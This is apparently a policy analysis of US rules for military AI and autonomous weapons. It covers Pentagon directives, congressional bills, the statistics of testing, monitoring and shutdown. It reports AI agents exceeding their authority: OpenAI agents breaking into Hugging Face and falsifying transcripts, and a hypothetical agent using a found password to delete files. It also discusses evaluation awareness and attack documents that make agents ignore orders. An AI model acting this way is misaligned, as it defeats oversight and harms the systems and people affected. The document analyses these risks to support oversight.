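The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from these reviews, along with autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, for example by jamming a radio. It also exempts supervised autonomous defenses that shoot at objects such as incoming missiles, because an officer on a ship under attack by dozens of missiles has no time to consider each one. All of these weapons must still meet the human judgment standard. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for any other weapon in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on such a waiver.

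The 2023 version of the directive applies only to the Pentagon and not to the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations abroad, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, because it is a policy and not a statute.

### The overdue update

A rewrite is in fact due. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in May that the directive needed updating, and in June President Trump ordered it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, which ran out in early September, and requires a review every year from then on. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by 4 December. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a text and kept it back.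 (The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues.)

The memorandum does not make clear whether the new version will be stricter. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, but it must also fit a policy of faster adoption. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, by which it means that they can be monitored and corrected as needed. A system would meet that definition even if a person only watched it and stepped in after it acted.

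In April the Pentagon revised its official targeting procedures without announcing the change, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report. The revised document describes current systems as having a "human in the loop," meaning a person initiates each action. It predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

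Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice, while the passage comes from a chapter on the future of targeting and describes a possibility. The document also warns against over-reliance on AI. But Directive 3000.09 contains no requirement as strong as the official's assurance, so the Pentagon could abandon the practice without breaking its own rule.

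### What Congress would write into law

A statute would stop a defense secretary from changing the rules alone. Senator Slotkin's bill, which the U.S. Senate printed as the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, does this with three prohibitions. The Pentagon could not use AI:

- "For the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon."
- For the "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people or groups in the United States "without an individualized, articulable legal basis." It could never use AI solely to monitor activities that the Constitution protects, such as speech.
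- To employ "lethal force by autonomous weapon systems without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision."

The bill's prohibition on lethal force is weaker than its summary suggests. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes it as a ban on firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization." The bill reuses the directive's undefined phrase and adds the word "supervision." An operator who watches a group of drones without authorizing any individual strike might well satisfy that wording. The bill also requires all other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the directive "dated January 25, 2023," which would tie the Pentagon to the version the president has told it to replace.

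The defense secretary could waive the lethal-force prohibition, but not the other two, for up to a year at a time. Congress would learn of a waiver within five days of its issue. The secretary would have to certify personally that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver, and that the system is no more likely to act against its commander's intent than trained human operators doing the same job in the same conditions. Applied honestly, the comparison with human operators is a demanding test, because it needs a documented human error rate, which may not exist for many combat tasks.

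The Senate committee's version of the NDAA goes further in most respects. It largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, two senior Democrats on military matters. The committee's Republican majority agreed to include the language in the base text, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Slotkin had told NOTUS that inclusion in the base text meant bipartisan agreement.

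The committee's text would put the human judgment standard into law and require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." Systems would need a way for people to intervene, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Supporters evidently see no conflict between using more of these weapons and supervising them more closely, although close supervision gets harder as their use grows.

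Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes the definition of ultimate human responsibility that much of this depends on. It includes being able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system." Because of that "or," a lawyer could argue that a working off switch is enough. The definition also requires people to be able to ensure that the weapon complies with the law and to understand the context in which it operates. These requirements make the argument harder but don't settle whether anybody has to approve a strike in advance. The committee would have the Pentagon sort its systems into two tiers by risk, with more human judgment for the riskier tier.

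Just Security calls the committee's ban on lethal force without appropriate judgment stronger than Slotkin's because it has no waiver. The wording is stronger, but the Pentagon largely interprets the standard for itself, so a secretary may not need a waiver in practice.

The House version is less prescriptive, but it would extend the directive to more kinds of AI. Section 1524, from Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, would require the Pentagon to update the directive to also cover AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. That includes software for planning operations, developing targets and matching weapons to them. The update would have to address human responsibility, testing, training and the ability to intervene, but the Pentagon would write the rules.

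In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change." He said the Pentagon relied heavily on AI tools to plan strikes in the war with Iran. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover planning tools that don't fire weapons, even if their output in effect determines what the armed forces attack.

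The most specific proposal is a separate House bill from Jacobs, the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer and the Michigan Republican Tom Barrett. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. Oversight alone, the weakest of those options, would satisfy that wording. But for five years commanders would also have to verify every AI-generated target with a source that does not use AI. An inspector could check compliance with that requirement, but not with a standard like "appropriate." The bill exempts missile defense.

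### Nuclear launch

Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons has the widest support of any of these ideas and changes the least. The defense act for fiscal 2025 already says it is US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but the act sets no procedure or penalty for that policy. The Biden administration's guidance on AI in national security also barred agencies from removing people from steps critical to a president's nuclear decision. Trump's June memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum underlying that guidance, along with the memorandum's "associated guidance."

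A statutory ban would be firmer than either. The Senate committee would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon," and members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association. Senator Slotkin's wording covers the execution rather than the decision, so read literally it might also reach software that merely transmits or carries out a human order. However, her office's summary of the bill, *AI Guardrails Act*, gives the aim as leaving the decision with the president alone.

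Neither wording covers the information a president acts on. Suppose a program that combines radar and satellite data reports forty incoming missiles when there are none. The president has a few minutes, believes the report and orders a launch. A human made the decision and humans carried it out, so nobody broke either rule. Senator Gillibrand's bill would go further and bar AI from nuclear targeting, but a false warning would still reach the president.

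### One target every 86 seconds

The same difficulty already arises with conventional weapons. According to Just Security, the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran, about ten times what it could process before it had Maven. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds.

How long a person can spend on each target depends on how many people share the work. At 1,000 targets a day, reviewed around the clock, each reviewer has 86.4 × *n* ÷ *k* seconds per target, where *n* is the number of reviewers on duty and *k* is the number who must examine each target. A single reviewer has 86 seconds. Ten reviewers who divide the targets among themselves have 14.4 minutes for each, but less than five minutes if an analyst, a lawyer and a senior officer must all examine every target. Giving each target an hour of one person's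 attention requires 42 people on duty, or 84 in total if they work twelve-hour shifts.

Those numbers are possible for the US military, so the pace alone doesn't prove that nobody checked the targets properly. But adding staff doesn't speed up a step that only one person can perform. If a single commander has to approve every target, they have 86 seconds for each. At a tenth of the volume, they would have more than 14 minutes.

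The average also covers targets that allow very different amounts of preparation. Staff can study a fixed target such as an air base months before a war, and the first day of a planned campaign probably includes many of those. Mobile launchers appear without notice and several at a time. The Pentagon's chief digital official later stated in a sworn declaration that a version of the Grok chatbot had contributed to work in Maven that supported strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, an average of one every 173 seconds. Neither figure includes the number of reviewers, which is needed to work out how much time they could spend on each target.

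Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for urgent defenses. At the five-second minimum, one person could approve 720 targets an hour, or the first day's thousand targets in 83 minutes. The rule would keep a weapon from firing before anybody could react, but it would not allow enough time to check whether a building is still a barracks.

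Even when they have enough time, people tend to defer to a computer's recommendation despite having evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. Just Security cites reports that operators of Lavender, a system Israel has used to generate targets, often treated its recommendations as if a person had made the decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that people who supervise fast systems slip into approving whatever appears on the screen. The specialists Bollinger and colleagues interviewed described much the same habit among users of AI agents.

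This evidence is consistent but not precise. Reporting on Lavender can show that deference happened, without showing how many bad targets a more alert operator would have caught. That catch rate matters a great deal. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors let 10 through, while reviewers who catch 20% let 40 through, and both groups can truthfully report that a human approved every strike. (The numbers are invented.)

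Bad strikes can also have causes largely unrelated to software. During the same opening period, a strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, NDTV reported. Nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error. According to the latest reporting cited by Just Security, commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If so, keeping the decision with people did not prevent the strike, even though they had the information they needed. The proposal to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source would not necessarily have helped, because an old photograph would count as a non-AI source.

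### When the machine may be better

Military leaders disagree about how much to insist on human control. Admiral Frank Bradley, who testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee in April, has insisted on it, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, takes the opposite view for some tasks. Stassis (2026) reported in *‘Let the AI do it’* that Kendall argued at a round table in July that human operators aren't perfect either, and that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, the armed forces should "let the AI do it."

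Kendall's argument is conditional but serious. If a machine made half as many mistakes as a tired officer, a rule that gave the decision to the officer would lead to more innocent deaths. Slotkin's office rejects this reasoning in its summary of her bill, arguing that some decisions must stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making" because somebody must be accountable for them. Her bill is less absolute. Its waiver applies Kendall's test by comparing error rates, and adds a deadline and a signature requirement.

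Much of the dispute is therefore about whether anyone can tell when the condition is met. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security. Its overall error rate was two and a half times the analysts', so it would have failed the waiver test by a wide margin. Maven has had years to improve since then, and it may now do better than analysts in good weather. The result in snow is still a concern, because software that learns from examples can get much worse in conditions that its training didn't include. Its average accuracy in one place may therefore mislead a commander in another.

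Clark pointed out in Air & Space Forces Magazine that a conventional strike plan passes through many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. An AI system may consider the same factors, but it is almost impossible to see how it arrived at its plan. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general and the service's former chief information officer, also favors oversight by Congress, but he worries that lawmakers will be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves.

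Nobody can control a drone once an enemy jams the link to its operator, so whether it then abandons the mission or continues alone must be decided in advance. Americans for Responsible Innovation regards jamming as the strongest military case for autonomy, and also the most dangerous, because no one can call the weapon back.

### A drone swarm and a software agent

Two hypothetical cases show what these rules would cover. In the first, an officer launches 300 one-way attack drones with orders to find and destroy any mobile missile launcher and its crew in a certain area during the next two hours. The drones choose their own targets. In the second, an AI agent defending a Pentagon network traces an intrusion to a private company's server. It logs in with a password it found and starts deleting files, although nobody has authorized it to leave the Pentagon's network.

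| Rule | Drone swarm | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Covered, with senior review before development and before fielding | Excluded |
| AI Guardrails Act | Covered, unless the secretary grants a waiver | Not covered, unless it monitors or targets people in the United States |
| Senate committee's NDAA text | Covered, with human supervision and a fail-safe | Probably not covered, unless it counts as a system for targeting or using force |
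| House NDAA, Section 1524 | Covered | Covered only if its work influences decisions about the use of force |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs bill | Covered, with non-AI verification of targets | Not covered |

These rules were written for weapons like the swarm, and the Pentagon is preparing to buy more of them. On 30 September Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a plan for a separate autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

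Under Directive 3000.09 the swarm is autonomous, because "any missile launcher" is a type of target and not a specific group. It attacks rather than defends, so no exemption applies. The officer exercises judgment by choosing the area, time and target type, and the three senior officials would decide whether that is "appropriate". If they approved, the swarm could make 300 attacks with no further human decision. The Senate committee's text would add that people must be able to intervene, but the swarm would still depend on its fail-safe if communications were jammed. The House bill's verification rule would be the hardest to satisfy, because a commander can't check a launcher against a second source if a drone found it ten seconds ago. For five years, the bill might therefore limit such swarms to targets that people had already confirmed.

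Software agents mostly fall outside the directive, which excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" and anything that isn't a weapon system. The cyber exclusion is deliberate. The 2012 version of *DoDD 3000.09* had a similar one, and the Pentagon kept it when it rewrote the policy. The directive also doesn't cover the hypothetical agent that opened a forbidden database to reconcile spare-parts records, because that agent is not a weapon.

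Other rules apply to the agent, but they set general aims and don't specify any decision that it must leave to a person. The June memorandum requires all AI in national security work to be controllable, and the Pentagon's ethical principles call for the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Congress could close the gap by reserving one more decision for people, for instance by requiring an officer's approval before any agent enters an outside network. That would give investigators a clear breach to punish and would probably make commanders more careful about what they deploy. But the rule would still depend on the agent stopping at the boundary to ask. In July, many of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after noting in their reasoning that it was off limits.

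## Testing and approval before use

An order to ask permission before entering an outside network is only useful if the agent obeys it, and testers can check that in advance. They can build a copy of the network, leave a password where the agent will find it, and see whether it asks permission before using it. A rule can then bar the armed forces from using the agent until it passes the test and an official signs off.

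An approval process needs a defined use, a test that resembles that use, a pass/fail threshold, and an official who can refuse approval. For the spare-parts agent, the use might be reconciling records with access to three named databases. Testers would give it copies of those databases with some figures missing to see whether it looks for them elsewhere. The threshold might be one unauthorized login in 10,000 tasks. Without a threshold, testers can call almost any result acceptable afterward. The official should not work for the office that is waiting for the agent.

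Defining the use is hard with general-purpose models. Pentagon officials counted 378 AI use cases across the department in February, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. By July, GenAI.mil had more than 100,000 custom agents, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). These figures are compatible because one use case may cover many agents, but reviewing each agent for an hour would occupy 50 full-time reviewers for a year.

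Good performance on one task is weak evidence of good performance on another. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions. HalluLens dates from 2025, and newer models probably do better, but a commander still needs test results for the intended task.

### Senator Gillibrand's bill

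The most detailed gate proposed in Congress this year is in Senator Gillibrand's bill, which the U.S. Senate printed as the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. She introduced it on 2 June without co-sponsors. The defense secretary would have to designate these uses of AI as high-consequence:

- Selecting targets for nuclear weapons, or carrying out their launch or detonation.
- Supporting decisions about lethal targeting, for example by combining intelligence or recommending targets.
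- Supporting cyber operations that are "intended or reasonably likely" to have effects outside Pentagon systems.
- Autonomous weapons, including those that an operator supervises.
- Analyzing individual Americans inside the United States, for example by tracking their movements or compiling a watchlist.

The secretary would also have to designate any other category that he judges to carry a material risk of death, unlawful force or major mission failure. The bill's definitions mention nuclear command and mission-critical logistics, but neither is on the mandatory list. A program that warns of incoming missiles, or an agent that manages spare parts, might therefore need approval only if the secretary designated its category.

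The cyber category has a different problem, which is that the Pentagon may need to test an agent to find out whether the bill covers it. An agent that defends a Pentagon network is not supposed to have effects anywhere else, but the bill covers it if it is "reasonably likely" to break into a company's server.

An official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must determine in writing that each high-consequence use meets the bill's requirements. The bill requires only one such official, whereas Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon. But the bill covers much software that the directive leaves out.

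The official must ensure that the Pentagon has completed "realistic developmental and operational testing and evaluation" under expected conditions, including enemy interference where feasible. Developmental testing checks whether a system works as designed, and operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can use it in a realistic mission. The Pentagon would also have to complete a legal review, document how the system can fail, train its operators, and set up logging, monitoring and shutdown procedures.

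The bill requires testing "sufficient to assess" how the system performs, but it sets no threshold for passing. An agent could complete every test, do badly in several, and still meet the letter of the requirement. The official could refuse to sign, but the bill does not specify when he must.

The secretary would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment in a new category of use, or up to 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. Even then, the Pentagon would have to finish the testing and get the signature before deployment. The notice requirement applies to each category, not each system, so once the Pentagon had reported AI for recommending targets, it might not have to notify Congress about the next such program.

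### Prohibition or conditions

Under Secretary Michael opposes this kind of restriction. In June, objecting to the House defense appropriations bill, he urged Congress to drop limits on AI and data centers because they would hold back modernization and innovation, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Congressional Restrictions Would Limit AI Development, Pentagon Claims* (2026). He was not objecting to Gillibrand's bill, but the same objection to hers would be that it prohibits the military from using AI.

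In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who studies military technology, called it misleading to suggest that the legislation would "prohibit" such use. He meant this as a criticism of the bill, because an under secretary such as Michael, a strong advocate of military AI, could approve the uses that worry its supporters.

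González is right about most software. Analysts could use AI to recommend targets, and cyber teams could use it against a foreign network, once an official had signed off. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) quoted Becca Wasser, defense lead at Bloomberg Economics, as saying that in many respects the bill puts long-standing norms on paper.

The bill also bans some uses outright. The Pentagon could not use AI to select nuclear targets or carry out a launch, even though the bill lists both among the uses that need approval. The Pentagon also could not develop, buy, field or use autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions. These cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defenses against attacks on bases and crewed vehicles, the interception of surface-to-air missiles, and non-lethal devices such as jammers when troops use them against equipment.

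The secretary would have to certify even these excepted weapons, and the Pentagon would be right to object to how the bill words this requirement. The bill allows the Pentagon to develop such a weapon only if the secretary certifies that it has already completed realistic operational testing, which is impossible for a weapon that hasn't been developed. The same condition applies to using one. Because semi-autonomous weapons include ordinary homing missiles, the bill, read literally, might bar troops from firing missiles they already have until the secretary had certified each type. Gillibrand presumably did not intend either result, and changing a few words would fix both.

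For any other autonomous weapon, such as the hypothetical swarm of 300 drones that hunt missile launchers, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution naming the system and its mission. The bill limits Senate debate to ten hours, and the permission would expire after three years. The secretary's request would have to include a legal opinion and a plan to prevent unintended escalation, but not test results, so Congress could vote on a weapon without knowing how well it works.

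John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Responsible Statecraft that he prefers such a vote to a waiver that the executive branch can grant itself. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association considered the exceptions very strict but conceded that a determined Pentagon will find a way around Congress.

The approval requirement has made little progress. *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, lists the provisions that entered the Senate committee's NDAA, including the ban on AI for nuclear launch and a strategy for testing the Pentagon's AI for biological risks. It does not mention written approval of high-consequence uses. The committee did adopt test criteria for autonomous weapons and military AI from other Democrats' bills. According to the Arms Control Association, these would require the Pentagon's operational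 test office to ensure that systems work "against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough "to minimize failures." That text has no numerical threshold either. The administration wants to cut the test office's budget by two-thirds.

### The framework Congress has already ordered

One testing requirement is already law. Section 1533 of the NDAA for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a team drawn from several of its offices, under the chief digital and AI officer. The team must write a common framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and checks against the Pentagon's ethical principles. It must also create a process for reviewing and approving proposed uses. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, gives the effective date as 18 December 2025.

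| Deadline | Duty | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team | No public confirmation |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the offices that will lead on each area of use | Not yet due |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework | Not yet due |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems | Not yet due |
| 31 December 2030 | Team ends and another office takes over | Not yet due |

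The Pentagon may have met the June deadline despite the lack of confirmation, because it has to brief only the congressional defense committees. Each briefing is due within 30 days of completing a step, so the Pentagon owes no briefing on a step it never completes. Its record on its own plan for responsible AI is mixed. GAO found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

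Americans for Responsible Innovation, which says it helped keep Section 1533 in the final act, argues that the law replaces ad hoc checks with permanent ones. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, are more cautious, noting that Congress set no performance threshold and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. They accept, though, that a threshold written into law could soon become outdated.

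They also question which systems count as major. Section 1533 requires an assessment only if a system has at least 500 Pentagon users a year and affects an important information system. GenAI.mil probably qualifies, but a program that recommends targets to 40 officers does not, even if its recommendations could kill many people. The law also excludes systems that the Pentagon uses solely for research or testing, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

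The larger weakness is that Section 1533 does not stop anyone from using a model before its assessment. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to deploy the newest frontier models within 30 days of their public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Basumallik and colleagues quote his judgment that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." His strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The board might therefore be able to waive a threshold in the new team's framework unless Congress had written that threshold into law.

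### What "governable" would have to mean in a test

The framework must cover a set of ethical principles dating from February 2020. One is that AI should be "governable," meaning that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in ways they did not intend.

A frontier model is harder to assess than a missile, partly because it can do so many things that nobody can list its unintended consequences beforehand. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that good testing should show that a system operates as intended and that its operators understand its limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes red-teaming before deployment, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail, and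 standard safety thresholds for purchases.

A convincing test of an agent would have to do more than check that the off switch works. Testers could give the agent a task that it can finish only by exceeding its authority, hide the test among ordinary work, and time how long the operators take to notice and stop it. The timing matters because even a perfect switch would not have helped during the eight days before OpenAI noticed the July attack. The test should also include copies of the agent and any programs it has started, because stopping one process may leave the others running. If the agent is supposed to ask permission, a real person should sometimes refuse, to see whether the agent complies.

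### How many clean runs are enough

An agent that completes *n* test runs without an unsanctioned action could still have a true failure rate above zero. If the chance of failure in each run is *p*, the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, *n* runs would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

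Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, they need about 47,000 in total. Short tests prove much less. Five of the models in the UK institute's July comparison took no unauthorized actions in a combined 44 runs, but 3/44 is nearly 7%, so that result can't rule out an average failure rate of one run in 15.

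The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, the test conditions match real use, the system stays the same, and testers notice every failure. If testers notice only 80% of failures, they need 37,500 clean runs rather than 30,000. Independence matters more, because if the 30,000 runs consist of 300 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the agent always does the same thing in the same scenario, the testers have only 300 independent results and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%.

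Thirty thousand runs is feasible for short tasks. If each run takes an hour and testers run 100 copies at once, they finish in under 13 days, well within Hegseth's 30 days. If each run takes eight hours, they need 100 days. They could run more copies, but someone still has to check the records, and METR had to use an AI model to read most of the July transcripts.

Even a very low failure rate produces many failures at the Pentagon's scale. If each of the 2 million people who use GenAI.mil in a week gave an agent one task, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 200 failures a week. Most might be as minor as opening the wrong folder. To expect only one failure a week, the Pentagon would need a rate of 1 in 2 million, and showing that would take 6 million runs without a failure. Maven handles fewer tasks, but the stakes are higher. War on the Rocks reports that its managers claim it can now help process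 5,000 targets in a day. At that pace, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one error every two days on average.

A test with no failures can't rule out these rates, though an agent that passes 30,000 runs may be much safer than they suggest.

### Why a clean test can mislead

Frontier models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one test record and one real one, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. People scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5. Both people and models did better on records of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which suggests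 that agent tests are harder to disguise.

Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at this. The agents that detected the copy of Epoch's website in October are a more recent but less systematic example.

Test results overstate an agent's safety if it behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. Suppose an agent recognizes nine tests in ten and never misbehaves in those. Then only about 3,000 of 30,000 clean runs are evidence of how it acts in real use, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehavior rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Testers don't know how many runs to discard, because they can't be sure which ones the agent recognized. An agent could also mistake a live network for an exercise and attack it more freely.

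Real tasks may also last longer than tests. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding its authority in each hour, a 100-hour task carries a risk of about 1%. The hourly risk may also change during the task. An hour-long test of one agent would have missed what OpenAI's agents organized over several days in July.

Approval applies to the tested model, which the supplier may replace within months. War on the Rocks argues that this makes "test now, deploy forever" obsolete. If a supplier updates its model every two months and a full test takes 100 days, the results never describe the current model. Directive 3000.09 requires a new review when a weapon changes substantially. Gillibrand's bill would require the secretary to report substantial changes to the few autonomous weapons it allows. For other high-consequence software, the bill would require monitoring but doesn't specify when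 an update needs a new approval.

Calculated failure rates are even less useful against an enemy. The rule of three applies to failures that happen by chance, but an enemy looks for them on purpose. Suppose one document in 50,000 contains wording that makes an agent ignore its orders. The agent would rarely encounter one in normal use. A foreign intelligence service could buy access to the commercial version of the same model, try documents until one works, and then send it to the Pentagon. Red-teaming helps because testers search the same way, but they have weeks before deployment, while an enemy can keep searching for as long as the model is in use.

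### Fielding in stages

The usual reply is that nobody should rely on a single test. The Pentagon can first test a model in an isolated environment, then give it to a small group of users, expand only if the results are good, and retest after each update. The fiscal 2026 act ordered a task force on AI "sandboxes," where staff can try out models without affecting operational systems. The Federation of American Scientists wants benchmarking to continue throughout a model's life.

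A pilot can be a much better test than a laboratory trial. If 1,000 people each give an agent ten tasks a week, they produce 30,000 runs in three weeks, using real work and real data. Because the tasks are real, the agent has little evidence that it is being tested. Retesting can be quick if testers keep a library of scenarios and run it automatically on every new version.

The drawback of a pilot is that its failures happen on real systems. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, those three weeks produce about 30 unsanctioned actions on Pentagon systems. That may be acceptable when the worst likely outcome is a wrongly opened file, provided somebody notices, but it isn't when the agent recommends people to kill. Pilots are too dangerous for most of the uses that Gillibrand's bill treats as high-consequence.

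Small pilots also miss problems that appear only at scale. Nobody knows whether 20 of OpenAI's agents would have organized the attack that hundreds of them joined in July. The armed forces can't always expand gradually. A pilot of Maven at 50 targets a day would not have shown how the software, or the officers checking it, would perform at the pace of the first day against Iran.

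## Containment, monitoring and shutdown during use

Some failures will appear only when a system is in full use, however carefully it was tested, so the armed forces also depend on safeguards that operate while it is running. They can limit what the system can access, record what it does, raise an alarm when something looks wrong, disconnect it, repair the damage and report the incident to someone outside the unit. Companies do all of this in ordinary data centers. It is harder on a classified network, where few people are allowed to inspect the system, and harder still on a battlefield, where an enemy is trying to cut communications and switching a system off may get people killed.

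### Limits on what an agent can reach

Containment can work even if nobody notices that anything is wrong. For example, the hypothetical agent that reconciles spare-parts records might have an account that opens only three databases, and the network might block its machine from connecting to any others. The agent then couldn't use a password left in a file to reach another database.

The Pentagon keeps classified networks apart from the public internet, which provides some containment. An agent on a properly isolated network could not have reached Hugging Face. But isolation doesn't protect systems inside the network from an agent that is already there, and commanders want AI largely because it can combine information from many sources. Software that recommends targets may need satellite images, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly troops. Each connection makes the software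 more useful but also gives it another system to misuse. Somebody also has to keep track of what each agent is allowed to do. Most of the 100,000 custom agents on GenAI.mil probably have narrow permissions, but a few forgotten exceptions would be enough to cause problems.

For a weapon, the limits are mainly an area and a period of time. Software on a drone can enforce both without a link to its operator, so they still work when the link is jammed. But they depend on accurate navigation, and an enemy that transmits false positioning signals might draw a drone out of its area while its software still places it inside.

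Section 1513 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to build a cybersecurity framework for the AI it buys, according to *Binders won’t stop bullets*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. The framework is to become part of existing purchasing rules and of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program, which checks how well contractors protect sensitive information. A first status report to Congress was due in mid-June. The article notes that the deadline has passed but does not report that the Pentagon missed it.

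Cybersecurity rules mostly keep intruders out. A supplier could fully protect its model from theft and still deliver an agent that accesses systems it shouldn't once the Pentagon installs it. Section 1513 will help against runaway AI only if the framework also limits what a purchased system can access from inside the Pentagon's networks.

### Logs and alarms

After an incident, investigators need to establish which agent did what, in what order and with whose permission, so each agent needs its own identity and a log it cannot edit. In July, OpenAI's agents falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts. On a classified network the log is probably classified too, so the engineers who built the model may not have clearance to read it.

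Battlefield logs can be lost, because a drone that loses its link has to store its records on board, and a one-way attack drone destroys them along with itself. The Senate committee's defense bill would require records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The hypothetical swarm of 300 drones could keep such records only by transmitting them before impact, when an enemy has the most reason to jam the signal.

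Logs also help only if they are reviewed. OpenAI's agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on their main board in six days, about eight a minute. No person can read entries that fast, so software has to flag the suspicious ones, and its usefulness depends heavily on its error rate.

Suppose a share *p* of tasks involves an unsanctioned action, and a monitor catches a share *c* of those tasks and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. The chance that a flagged task involves an unsanctioned action is then *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

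In the earlier GenAI.mil example, 2 million tasks a week produced 200 violations. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one innocent task in 1,000 raises about 2,180 alarms a week, of which 180, or about 8%, are real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them takes four or five full-time staff, which the Pentagon could easily afford. If the monitor wrongly flags one innocent task in 100, it raises about 20,000 alarms a week, and fewer than 1% are real. Checking those would take 42 full-time staff, most of whom would soon expect every alarm to be false.

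### What a delay costs

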